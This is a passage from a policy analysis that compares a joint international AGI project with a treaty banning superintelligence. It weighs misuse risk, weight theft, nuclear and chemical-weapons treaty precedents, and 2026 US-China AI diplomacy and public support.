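In biology the evidence is much more mixed. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use leading language models without their safety filters. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in summer 2025 on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence.

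Four of the 77 people with AI and five of the 76 without it completed the three core tasks. So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues pooled the data from all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

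AISI found a larger effect on planning. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds*, non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely to write a workable protocol for recreating a virus as those with only the internet. The two results are compatible, because someone can write a good plan and still fail to carry it out. Neither result shows how much the models of late 2026 would help.

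### What a ban would leave behind

A ban would leave already published models in circulation. As AISI explains, a developer that publishes a model's weights can no longer monitor its users, block them or withdraw the model. Users can often reverse the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. This takes little compute, so even MIRI's limits on further training would probably not prevent it.

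But a ban could stop published models from catching up with closed ones. Defenders now have perhaps 4 to 7 months between the release of a closed model with strong cyber capabilities and the release of a similar open model without safeguards. Under the MIRI agreement, developers could not legally train that open model unless better algorithms let them use less than 10²⁴ FLOP. The most dangerous existing capabilities would stay with the companies that already had them, as long as the weights were not published or stolen.

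Under Forethought's limit, open developers could keep catching up until they reached 10²⁷ FLOP, so the project's monopoly would give defenders extra time only against capabilities that took more compute than that. If GPT-6 Astra took less than twice as much compute as Grok 4, it fell below the limit, and the monopoly would give defenders no extra time against its cyber capabilities.

The date of a ban therefore matters for misuse as well as for monitoring. Signing the MIRI agreement in summer 2025 would have left the world with roughly the models that Hong and colleagues tested. Signing it at the end of 2026 would leave GLM-5.2 on private computers and GPT-6 Astra in OpenAI's data centres.

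Existing models could also become more dangerous without further training. The MIRI draft's definition of frontier training methods leaves out techniques that don't change a model's weights, such as prompting. AISI found that Mythos Preview got further in the simulated attack when it could process more text, and that it was still improving at the largest amount tested. Criminals with better software around an old model, or more money to run it, might eventually do things nobody could do when the ban began.

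That would probably still be slower than the present rate of progress. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber tasks models can reliably complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. If new models stopped arriving, companies and governments would have years to repair the flaws that existing models can find. This is probably the best argument for a ban as protection against cyberattacks.

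### Developing protective uses first

A ban would also prevent people from building some systems that could protect them. In Forethought's note on differential AI development, MacAskill argues that an international project should influence the order in which AI capabilities arrive by limiting those that pose major risks, permitting generally beneficial ones such as cancer screening, and speeding up those that help people deal with the risks.

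He would like systems that are superhuman at a few such tasks to exist before anyone builds more general or more dangerous AI. These tasks include forecasting, advising governments on policy, and identifying treaties that would benefit both sides. He calls these abilities "artificial wisdom". Governments could subsidize these systems, offer prizes for them, promise in advance to buy any that met a set standard, or have the project build them directly.

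Some of these systems would benefit a country even if its rival used them. If an AI could find agreements that made both the United States and China better off, Americans would benefit from China having it too.

MacAskill's examples mostly help people make decisions, and would give little direct protection against an attack. A supporter of a joint project could extend the argument to defence. The project could use its strongest model to find flaws in widely used software, and give the owners time to fix them before anyone else had an equally capable model. OpenAI has already said it would restrict GPT-6 Astra's full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. A project a year or two ahead of everyone else could give defenders much more time than they have now.

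In cybersecurity, however, the project can't really develop the protective capability first. A model that can find a flaw to repair it can usually also help someone exploit it, so the project would create both capabilities at once and could only give defenders access before attackers. Differential development works better for systems that are hard to misuse, such as one that forecasts the results of a policy.

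Scher and colleagues also doubt that defence can always keep up. They expect AI to enable some technologies that are cheap to attack with and infeasible to defend against, and suggest biological weapons as one example. Even where defenders would eventually win, attackers might have the advantage for a while. For example, early warning of a new kind of pathogen helps less if nobody can produce a vaccine in time.

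A ban would still allow some protective AI, since the MIRI agreement permits exemptions for uses such as medicine. A new general model that was excellent at repairing software would be much harder to exempt, because it would probably also be good at AI research.

### One stolen copy

The advantage of giving defenders access first depends on keeping the weights secret. If a thief published them, everyone would have a more capable model than a ban would have allowed anyone to build.

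Controls on chips would not solve this, because running a model takes far less hardware than training it. The MIRI agreement would leave clusters of up to sixteen H100 chips unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a model with a trillion weights at one byte each. Forethought's draft treaty lists the right to buy such chips as a benefit of membership, but a thief might live in a member country or use chips bought earlier. A thief with so few chips could run only a few copies of the model, but those might be enough to plan a serious attack.

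As an illustration, if defenders need 12 months to prepare for each new model and the chance of theft is 2% a month, the chance that someone steals a model before the defenders are ready is about 22% (1 − 0.98¹²). If the project builds five such models in succession, the chance of at least one early theft rises to 70%. With a monthly risk of 0.2%, the chance across all five would be about 11%. The project therefore needs extremely good security for as long as it keeps building more dangerous models, not just when it first reaches AGI.

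Forethought's draft treaty defines a model as secure only if even a state could not steal it through a cyberattack and nobody could realistically alter it into an unsafe one. Today's models don't meet the second condition once someone has the weights. The draft also lets members publish weights by a two-thirds vote, which would be hard to reconcile with this definition for any dangerous model.

A defender of the project could argue that one well-guarded project would be safer than the several companies thieves can already target. A government that stole the weights might also keep them secret, so criminals would gain nothing. These are good reasons to prefer a joint project to the present competition, but weaker reasons to prefer it to a ban. Under a ban, thieves could still steal a company's closed model, but only one that already existed when the ban began.

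### What neither design reaches

Some dangerous models take so little compute to train that neither design can reliably control them. Righetti, Lukosiute and Black estimate in *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* that training AlphaFold 2 costs about $1 million at 2021 prices and perhaps as little as $50,000 on 2026 hardware. If an H100 costs $2 per hour, $50,000 buys about 9 × 10²² FLOP, based on Scher and colleagues' figures for the chip's speed.

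A training run of that size would be far below Forethought's limit. Under the MIRI agreement it would need inspectors' approval, but an unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s could finish it in about nine weeks. AlphaFold is a beneficial tool, but someone could build a harmful biological model with a similar amount of compute, and coding agents are making this kind of engineering easier.

Data may be a bigger obstacle than compute. Righetti and colleagues report that the protein data behind AlphaFold 2 cost about $12 billion and took decades to collect. They therefore suggest controlling access to new data on dangerous viruses. Developers can also leave such data out of a biological model's training. In October 2026, AISI found that this safeguard is effective but that further training may undo it.

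Righetti and colleagues also want DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. Screening would work whether the customer had used a published model, a stolen one or no AI at all. AISI recommends prompt security updates, strict access controls and thorough logging to protect against cyberattacks. Governments could require these measures without first choosing between a joint project and a ban.

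## What nuclear, satellite and weapons treaties show about pooling and prohibition

Governments faced a similar choice in 1946, when the United States proposed an international authority to run all dangerous atomic work and the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic weapons first. They adopted neither proposal. In later decades they pooled some technologies and prohibited some weapons, under conditions that only partly resemble those of AI.

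### 1946: one authority, or a ban first

In January 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs, the United Nations set up a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission to find a way to keep atomic energy peaceful. A State Department group under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, whose advisers included the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, thought inspections alone would not be enough. It suggested an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium production, run every dangerous plant and do its own weapons research. Countries would keep only safe facilities, such as power stations, under licence.

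Leneice Wu's *The Baruch Plan* (1972), a study for the US Congress, quotes one of the group's best arguments for a monopoly. If only the authority may run dangerous plants, a dangerous plant run by anyone else is a violation in itself, and inspectors don't have to prove what it is for. MAGIC and the MIRI agreement would have the same advantage, because an unauthorized training run above the cap would be illegal whatever its purpose. MacAskill's narrower monopoly would lack this advantage, because it covers only large runs with dangerous aims.

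The financier Bernard Baruch presented the American plan on 14 June 1946. He had added punishments to it and left mines in private hands. Andrei Gromyko gave the Soviet reply five days later. The table follows the summaries by Wu and in Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021).

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium resources | A ban on making and using atomic weapons |
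| American bombs | Destruction at a late stage, with no date | Destruction within three months |
| Dangerous work | The authority alone | National governments, for peaceful purposes |
| Inspection | Free access for the authority's staff | A committee to study it |
| Punishment | Sanctions that no country could veto | National laws, with the Security Council veto intact |

The deepest disagreement was perhaps over the order of steps. The United States had sent most of its soldiers home while the Soviet Union kept a large army, and American officials did not want to give up the bomb before they knew that controls worked. That order required the Soviet Union to open its territory while the Americans went on making bombs. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, said the Soviet Union had only two cards, American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and the plan would make it show both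 before the United States decided whether to keep playing.

Intelsat for AGI would put China in a position similar to the Soviet Union's under the Baruch Plan, since the project would keep training larger models while outsiders accepted inspections. Baruch at least promised that the American nuclear monopoly would end. The MIRI agreement mostly avoids this problem by applying the same cap to the United States and China from the start.

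In 1947, Soviet and American negotiators could not agree on what it meant to destroy an atomic bomb. The Soviet delegation proposed destroying all atomic weapons, and the American delegate replied that the real danger was the nuclear fuel inside them, which would survive. A ban on AI training raises a similar difficulty, because companies that stop training still have their chips.

Baruch wanted inspectors to have free access to every country. The Soviet Union would accept periodic visits to declared plants, but its proposals did little about secret ones. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* takes the plan's failure as evidence that countries resist giving up sovereignty, and describes the sovereignty they give up in arms control as largely symbolic. In 1946 the loss would have been more than symbolic because, as Zaidi and Dafoe point out, inspections could have shown the United States which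 Soviet facilities to attack. They doubt that any scheme could have reassured one side without endangering the other.

The Soviet position softened a little. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov asked Stalin in November 1946 to approve permanent inspection bodies within the Security Council system, because the Americans were criticising the Soviet proposals for lacking any international control. Stalin agreed two days later. The concession may have been mainly for show, since in August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb.

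The Security Council's five permanent members can veto its decisions, and Baruch insisted that none of them should be able to veto punishment for an atomic violation. The United States had wanted the veto at the UN's founding because it would not let other countries send American forces to war. Critics such as Acheson thought removing the veto would have little practical value. They reasoned that if a great power broke the treaty, the only serious remedy would be war, which other countries could wage without the council's permission. The MIRI agreement follows this reasoning by letting any member act against a dangerous project and having the council review the attack.

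On 30 December 1946 the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on Baruch's plan. The Soviet Union could still veto the plan in the Security Council, which sent the report back for more work. The commission admitted in May 1948 that it was deadlocked. The talks stopped in November 1949, three months after the first Soviet atomic test.

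### What the failure says about the two designs

The talks were not a fair test of either design, because there was probably no agreement that both governments would have accepted. Truman told Baruch not to throw away the American gun until the rest of the world could not arm itself. Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that better policymaking would probably not have saved the plan.

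Each government proposed the design that suited its position. The country ahead wanted a shared authority that would take over in stages, and the country behind wanted an immediate ban. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected the atomic authority to be "in reality, probably… American". A rival will therefore look at who would run a joint AI project. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reports a similar argument by Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's lead.

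Overconfidence also made the Americans less willing to compromise. Many officials expected their monopoly to last for years, partly because they thought the Soviet Union lacked good uranium and the industry to use it. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, and the Soviet test came four years after the first American one. A government that overestimates its lead in AI would likewise see less reason to share control or accept a ban.

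The designers of the authority made technical mistakes too. They planned to give countries "denatured" uranium, supposedly useless for bombs, but Zaidi and Dafoe note that such denaturing is not technically possible. Prospectors later found uranium where nobody had expected it in 1946, so a monopoly on the known deposits would not have been enough. Both AI designs rely on a similar assumption, that advanced AI will continue to need large numbers of chips from a few factories.

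Some Americans wanted to use force instead. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed giving the Soviet Union an ultimatum to accept the Baruch Plan or have its atomic facilities bombed. The United States never did this, even though it was the only nuclear power, and Zaidi and Dafoe think one reason was that the public was tired of war. This is a bad sign for any AI agreement that depends on a threat to bomb a great power's data centres, especially since China can retaliate with nuclear weapons.

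### Pooling among allies

The wartime Manhattan Project is a better precedent for a US-led AI project than the Baruch Plan, because it produced a decisive weapon. Britain paused its own bomb programme and joined as a junior partner. According to Wu, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1944 that full collaboration would continue after the war. In April 1946 Truman refused to help Britain build production plants, and that year's Atomic Energy Act made such help illegal. Britain did not test a bomb until 1952.

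The smaller members of a joint AGI project would face the same risk. A ratified treaty would protect them better than Britain's secret executive agreement protected Britain, but Congress could still pass a law that conflicted with it. They would therefore have good reason to want chips on their own territory and a share of the encryption keys.

The Manhattan Project also leaked information to the Soviet Union through Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team. Hatz reports that Toby Ord, who has studied this history, expects key ideas about advanced AI to leak even under similar security. Rival teams would then stay close behind, leaving the leader very little time for safety research. If he is right, a joint project could not count on the long lead that MacAskill wants.

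Urenco, a uranium enrichment company, had an even more damaging leak. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands, already allies, agreed in 1970 to develop gas centrifuges together so that they could make reactor fuel without depending on the United States. The three governments supervise the company through a committee that decides unanimously. Despite the leak, the partnership has supplied reactor fuel for decades, which shows that states can share control of a technology that could also help them make bombs.

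In the early 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan worked for a Dutch subcontractor and had access to centrifuge designs. In 1975 he took the designs and his knowledge of the suppliers to Pakistan, where he used them in its nuclear weapons programme. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan still needed years to build working machines, whereas somebody who stole model weights could run the model almost immediately.

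A national project might have leaked too, since Khan worked for a Dutch company. But he needed only one careless firm, and every extra partner brings more staff and subcontractors.

### Intelsat and CERN

Intelsat shows that a dominant country may later give up some control. Its founding members signed an interim agreement in 1964, when the United States was far ahead in communications satellites and other countries wanted to use them. COMSAT, a private American company created by Congress, held about 61% of the shares and managed the system. Important decisions needed votes equal to COMSAT's share plus 12.5 percentage points, so the company could block them but could not make them alone. Under Intelsat for AGI, the United States would need a similar margin, 14.7 points beyond its own share, if every share carried a vote.

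The agreement was temporary, and other members used the renegotiation to reduce American control. Under the permanent agreements, which took effect in 1973, no member could have more than 40% of the votes on the board. An international staff gradually took over management from COMSAT. This supports MacAskill's idea of starting with a provisional arrangement that the United States would accept and improving it later.

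However, the United States needed its partners, because a satellite is of little use for international telephone calls unless the other country builds a ground station and lets the signal in. A government with AGI might need its partners much less.

Intelsat also failed to include the main rival. In 1971 the Soviet Union and eight allies founded Intersputnik, which gave each country one vote, whereas Intelsat weighted votes by investment. The split did little harm because two satellite networks can operate side by side, but a rival AGI project would defeat the purpose of an exclusive one. Intelsat is therefore good evidence that allies can run a profitable technology together, but not that outsiders will agree not to build their own.

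Twelve countries signed the convention for CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1953 because large particle accelerators were too expensive for most of them to build alone. CERN never tried to keep anyone out. Each member has one vote on the main policy questions, and richer countries pay more. The convention excludes military work and requires the laboratory to make its results public, so members have few secrets to protect from one another.

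CERN has lasted for more than 70 years, while the United States and the Soviet Union ran accelerators of their own that nobody had to inspect. This is encouraging for the bridge-powers blueprint, whose partners also want to share a cost that none can easily pay alone. CERN could also be a model for research that everybody wants to share, and Ho and colleagues cite it as a precedent for an international AI safety project. But it offers very little evidence about how a secret laboratory with a monopoly would work.

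### Three ways to restrict a weapon

The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, though they promised to pursue disarmament. The other members promised never to build any and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in return for access to peaceful nuclear technology. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues think the treaty became possible only when the United States and the Soviet Union could each destroy the other and both wanted to stop more countries from getting the bomb.

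The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has worked better than many people expected. President Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but only nine have them now. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and all three built bombs. North Korea joined, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. IAEA inspectors mostly visited declared sites and did not uncover Iraq's secret programme until after the 1991 Gulf War. Many governments have since given the agency wider access.

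Intelsat for AGI would offer outsiders a similarly unequal bargain, and the treaty is evidence that many countries will accept such terms. But the treaty's privileged group included the Soviet Union from the start and later China, so the strongest rivals did not have to accept a lower status. Under Forethought's plan, China would have to accept one. The MIRI agreement is closer to the treaty in this respect because it gives the United States and China equal positions above everyone else.

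The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 treated its members equally and banned a whole class of weapons, but it had no routine inspections. It was easy to sign because there were no inspections, the United States had already renounced its biological weapons in 1969, and both superpowers had nuclear weapons to rely on. The Soviet Union joined and then greatly expanded its secret programme, partly under the cover of a civilian agency, until the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

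In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the biological weapons programme until 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members complain to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. Governments later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

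Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can reply that they want inspectors from the beginning, but the case is still worrying for the MIRI agreement's restrictions on research. Biological laboratories and AI researchers can both use much of the same equipment for legal and illegal work. If a secret programme with tens of thousands of staff could continue for almost two decades, a few dozen AI researchers could probably hide for longer.

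The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 is the most encouraging precedent for a prohibition. It applies the same rules to every member, and inspectors watch the destruction of stockpiles and visit commercial chemical plants. Members also restrict trade in some chemicals with non-members. By 1993 the Cold War had ended, and the United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed to destroy most of their chemical weapons. The chemical industry helped design the inspections because it wanted to protect its ordinary business and its trade secrets.

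By July 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. The work took 26 years, even though almost everyone involved wanted to get rid of the weapons. Some governments cheated. Syria used chemical weapons again after joining in 2013, and Britain accused Russia of the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury.

The MIRI agreement could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule for inspecting suspicious sites. Any member can demand an inspection, and it goes ahead unless three quarters of the Executive Council vote to stop it. Adopting this rule would remove the American and Chinese vetoes over inspections in MIRI's draft, though a country could still refuse to let inspectors in. No member has ever used the convention's procedure, so it is unclear how well it would work against a great power.

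### The limits of these precedents

Zaidi and Dafoe list several ways in which AI differs from early nuclear technology. Governments controlled atomic research, while private companies do most AI development. The world had seen what an atomic bomb did to a city before the talks began, but the evidence that we could lose control of AI is much more theoretical. Additional nuclear weapons become less valuable once a country has enough to retaliate after any attack, whereas there is no known point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. If there is no such point, the two strongest countries may never reach the stalemate that made the Non-Proliferation Treaty possible.

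Rivals did not pool a technology of decisive military value in any of these cases. The Manhattan Project was a partnership of allies, and the Baruch Plan, which would have included the Soviet Union, failed. A joint project that included both the United States and China would be new. A project without China has better precedents, but in those cases the rival usually built its own version.

The prohibitions aren't a close match either, because none of them banned a product that was already earning its makers tens of billions of dollars a year. Chemical companies could accept a ban on nerve gas because they made their money from other things, whereas a ban on advanced AI would force AI companies to stop training the models their future sales depend on.

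## Which design governments are closer to accepting

Neither the United States nor China has committed to a joint AGI project or a ban on superintelligence. In late 2026 they were discussing how to warn each other about AI accidents. Such warnings would be useful under either design, but agreeing to them is far from accepting either design. A ban has more visible public support, while a US-led project would conflict less with what President Trump says he wants.

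### What each design asks for

The table compares the two most detailed drafts.

| | Intelsat for AGI | MIRI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Shares major decisions with allies, but keeps 52% of the votes and stays ahead | Gives up its lead, but China has to stop too |
| China | Stays below 10²⁷ FLOP and accepts inspections, in return for trade, restricted access and a little of the profit | Stays below 10²⁴ FLOP and accepts inspections, but has the same status as the United States |
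| Other states | Founders pay and get votes, while outsiders get benefits for staying below the limit | Accept inspections without a vote, but no longer have to fear a foreign superintelligence |
| AI companies | One or more become contractors, and the rest need permission for the largest runs | Keep their chips and existing models, but cannot train more capable general ones |

To ratify either agreement as a treaty, a US president would need the support of two thirds of the senators voting, which is more than either party has. Congress could instead approve it by ordinary majorities in both houses, as it does with many trade agreements. Congress would also have to forbid American companies from exceeding the training limit. Opponents would probably challenge MIRI's restrictions on research in court on free speech grounds.

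The joint project needs far more public money than a ban. MacAskill expects a training run to cost $1 trillion. If the founders paid in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay $520 billion and the other eight founders would pay $150 billion together. At the lower projection of $38 billion for 2030, the United States would pay about $20 billion and the other eight about $6 billion.

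Paying all 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies to do other work would cost governments $5 billion a year, at an illustrative $1 million each. Inspections would add to that, but most of the cost of a ban would fall on companies and their investors. Frudd's *Bessent* (2026), an Epoch Times article, quotes Trump as open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value".

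China's government would have its own difficulty with both drafts. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), President Xi Jinping has promoted open-source AI to developing countries and said that AI "should not be a solo performance by a single country". The joint project would be a monopoly led by Washington, which is close to what he was criticising, although Chinese companies could keep publishing models trained with less than 10²⁷ FLOP. Under MIRI's cap, they could publish hardly any general-purpose models better than existing ones.

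### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

At their Washington summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026), but they concern AI in general. The first round took place during that week's trade negotiations, according to China's commerce ministry (商务部). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng lead both the dialogue and the trade negotiations.

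The channel resembles an early step on the gradual route to a ban that Scher and colleagues sketched. But the September agreement covers only incidents, while their route would also have governments warn each other before major training runs. A joint project could use the channel just as well, for instance to explain an accident to a country outside the project.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that before the channel could work, each government would have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had said publicly which incidents would count or who would staff the channel.

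After the September summit, Trump rejected the central demand of a ban, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He also refused to share technology with China, saying "I would rather not integrate because we're leading by a lot," according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and he put the American lead at a year or more. These remarks rule out a project with China as a partner. They are compatible with Intelsat for AGI in its early years, when only allies would be members, though Trump has not offered to share control with allies.

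The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the summit of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks included this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. The Chinese account was more general. In Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to always keep AI under human control.

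Trump's statements that week were mixed. He told the APEC leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". But Frudd also quotes him as saying that he and Xi both want "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and will work on them together. Perhaps he would accept a few rules negotiated directly with Xi but nothing run by an international organisation. The MIRI agreement would begin with an executive council of just these two countries, but it would halt frontier training, which goes beyond moderate regulation.

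Competition over chips continued throughout. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to some advanced chips, and China objected. Bessent told an interviewer that the United States "must stay ahead". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the two countries can agree on, partly because China is close enough to the United States to believe it can catch up.

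The Taiwanese news report *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (聯合新聞網) dates the next round of the US-China AI dialogue to 27 November. Neither government is known to have announced a result. Trump and Xi also expected to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (The Straits Times).

### What other governments have signed

Governments have been more willing to create organisations for sharing AI than to restrict it. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries including China signed an agreement to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai. According to China Daily's *Agreement on global AI organization signed* (2026), the organisation is meant to promote cooperation and governance, and to spread the benefits of AI more evenly. Dawn's *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at Apec summit* reports that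 Xi Jinping campaigned for the organisation at the 2025 APEC summit, when the United States was already rejecting regulation through international bodies.

In October the United States brought together 16 other countries to endorse the Kyoto Vision for a Golden Age of Science. They promised to give researchers more access to AI tools, data and computing power, and to try new ways of funding science, according to IANS's *US, 16 nations back 'super intelligence' push* (2026). Six of the nine founders that MacAskill wants for Intelsat for AGI took part: the United States, Britain, New Zealand, Japan, South Korea and Germany. This suggests that Washington can bring most of the proposed founders together, but sharing tools with scientists is a much smaller commitment than paying for AGI and governing it jointly.

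None of these is a joint AGI project. The Shanghai organisation and the Kyoto declaration include no announced plan to build frontier models, and neither prohibits others from building them. The European laboratory that seven countries launched in December is closer to the bridge-powers blueprint because its members will share computing power, but it does not aim to build AGI either.

Calls at the United Nations have mostly been for oversight. In September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that people must keep control of AI (Aguirre, 2026, *Statement*). Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" that week, and Trump rejected any international governance of AI. At a later summit in Barbados, Guterres asked member states to agree by 2027 on a multilateral framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times).

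More than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for an international AI agency, according to PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026). The Elders, a group of former leaders, have suggested that a country could start the process by asking the UN General Assembly to have the International Law Commission draft a treaty. An agency could inspect data centres under either design, but governments would still have to decide whether it would supervise an authorised builder or enforce a halt.

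The talks on autonomous weapons show how slow this route can be. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, proposed starting negotiations on rules for weapons that can kill without human control. After a week in Geneva, governments agreed only to keep working on a possible accord until 2028, without committing to binding limits. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* explains that these talks need consensus, so one country can block an agreement that most of the others want. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular.

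A ban on superintelligence would in one respect be harder to negotiate than a ban on autonomous weapons, because it would stop a commercial product as well as a weapon. But it might also be easier, since a country could want autonomous weapons for itself and still fear a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

### Public, elite and government support for a ban

Polls suggest that most Americans would accept delay. In polling by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, 64% said that superintelligence should not be developed until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Roussel and colleagues, who cite this result, say that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborated it. In 2023, about 60% supported the institute's proposal for a six-month pause, and 43% of respondents in a YouGov poll were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction.

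These numbers support the general aim of a ban much better than they support a particular treaty. People can easily agree that a dangerous product should be safe before anyone builds it and still object to inspections, limits on what researchers can publish, or 20 years without better AI. The polls also aren't evidence against a joint project that promises to prove its models safe before going further, as MAGIC would. A more useful poll would describe both designs and their drawbacks, and ask people to choose.

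Elite support is also broad, but often for measures short of a ban. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* has more than 300 prominent supporters, including 11 former heads of state and ministers. In September 2025, it asked governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for 'red lines' on AI*. The unwritten understanding between the United States and China about military decisions is a very modest start. Former ministers can sign such appeals more freely than serving ones, who are held to what they promise.

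US Representative Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat, went further in November 2026, when she called on Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and said this could not wait until 2027. She was responding to an essay in which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, doubted that people could control a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. But she has only one of the 435 votes in the House, and a bill would also have to pass the Senate and get past a president who opposes anything that would "stifle" AI.

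The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, makes the usual case against such a law. According to Roussel and colleagues, it notes that Alibaba's chief executive has announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment, and argues that China would gain an enormous advantage if only the United States stopped. This is a good objection to a purely American ban. Supporters of the MIRI agreement would answer that China would have to stop at the same time, though they still have to show that China would agree.

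### Slowing down without stopping

Some of the people who build frontier AI want governments to be able to slow it down. In July 2026, employees of several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and several co-founders of Anthropic, according to Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates*. They did not ask any company to slow down yet (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also called for pacing in an essay in September.

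Pacing falls between the two designs. Several companies, rather than a single authorised builder, would keep developing AI, but governments would limit how fast models improved. If each year they let effective compute grow by a factor of *p* while algorithms improved threefold, they would have to multiply the cap on training compute by *p*/3 annually. The table starts from a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

| Permitted yearly growth in effective compute (*p*) | Yearly change in the cap | Cap after five years (FLOP) |
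|---|---|---|
| 3 | None | 10²⁷ |
| 2 | Falls by a third | 1.3 × 10²⁶ |
| 1 | Falls by two thirds | 4.1 × 10²⁴ |

A halt is the slowest possible pace, *p* = 1, at which models stop improving. At *p* = 2 progress continues at a moderate speed, and the inspectors' job is easier than under a halt. After five years, a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would still need about five months to reach the cap. The tools the employees want would therefore be useful for a ban or an exclusive project, but asking for them does not commit anyone to either.

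Companies can also support pacing more easily than a ban, because they can keep selling better models as long as their rivals face the same limit. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, but the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. A slowdown would give companies less reason to buy Nvidia's chips. The agreement that Trump and several executives signed in September relies mainly on self-regulation, and a company that slows down voluntarily can still lose customers to one that doesn't.

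Sam Altman of OpenAI and Amodei also briefed the UN Security Council that month. They asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. Governments could agree to all of this without limiting the size of training runs.

### A ban that starts without the superpowers

If the United States and China won't stop developing superintelligence, other countries could try to make them. Under one proposal, middle powers would sign a binding agreement to prevent anyone, including the superpowers, from developing it. Supporters argue that middle powers cannot win the race and that none of them can, on its own, persuade the leaders to stop. These countries' alternative is to ally with one of the leaders and hope that it keeps its technology under control and still respects their independence after it wins.

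Members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and imports of AI services from them. If a country kept developing superintelligence, members would tighten the export controls, then impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and eventually try to isolate its whole economy. Countries that joined would accept inspections like those in the MIRI agreement. The coalition could begin with whichever countries were willing, so a single government could not block it, as one could in the autonomous weapons talks.

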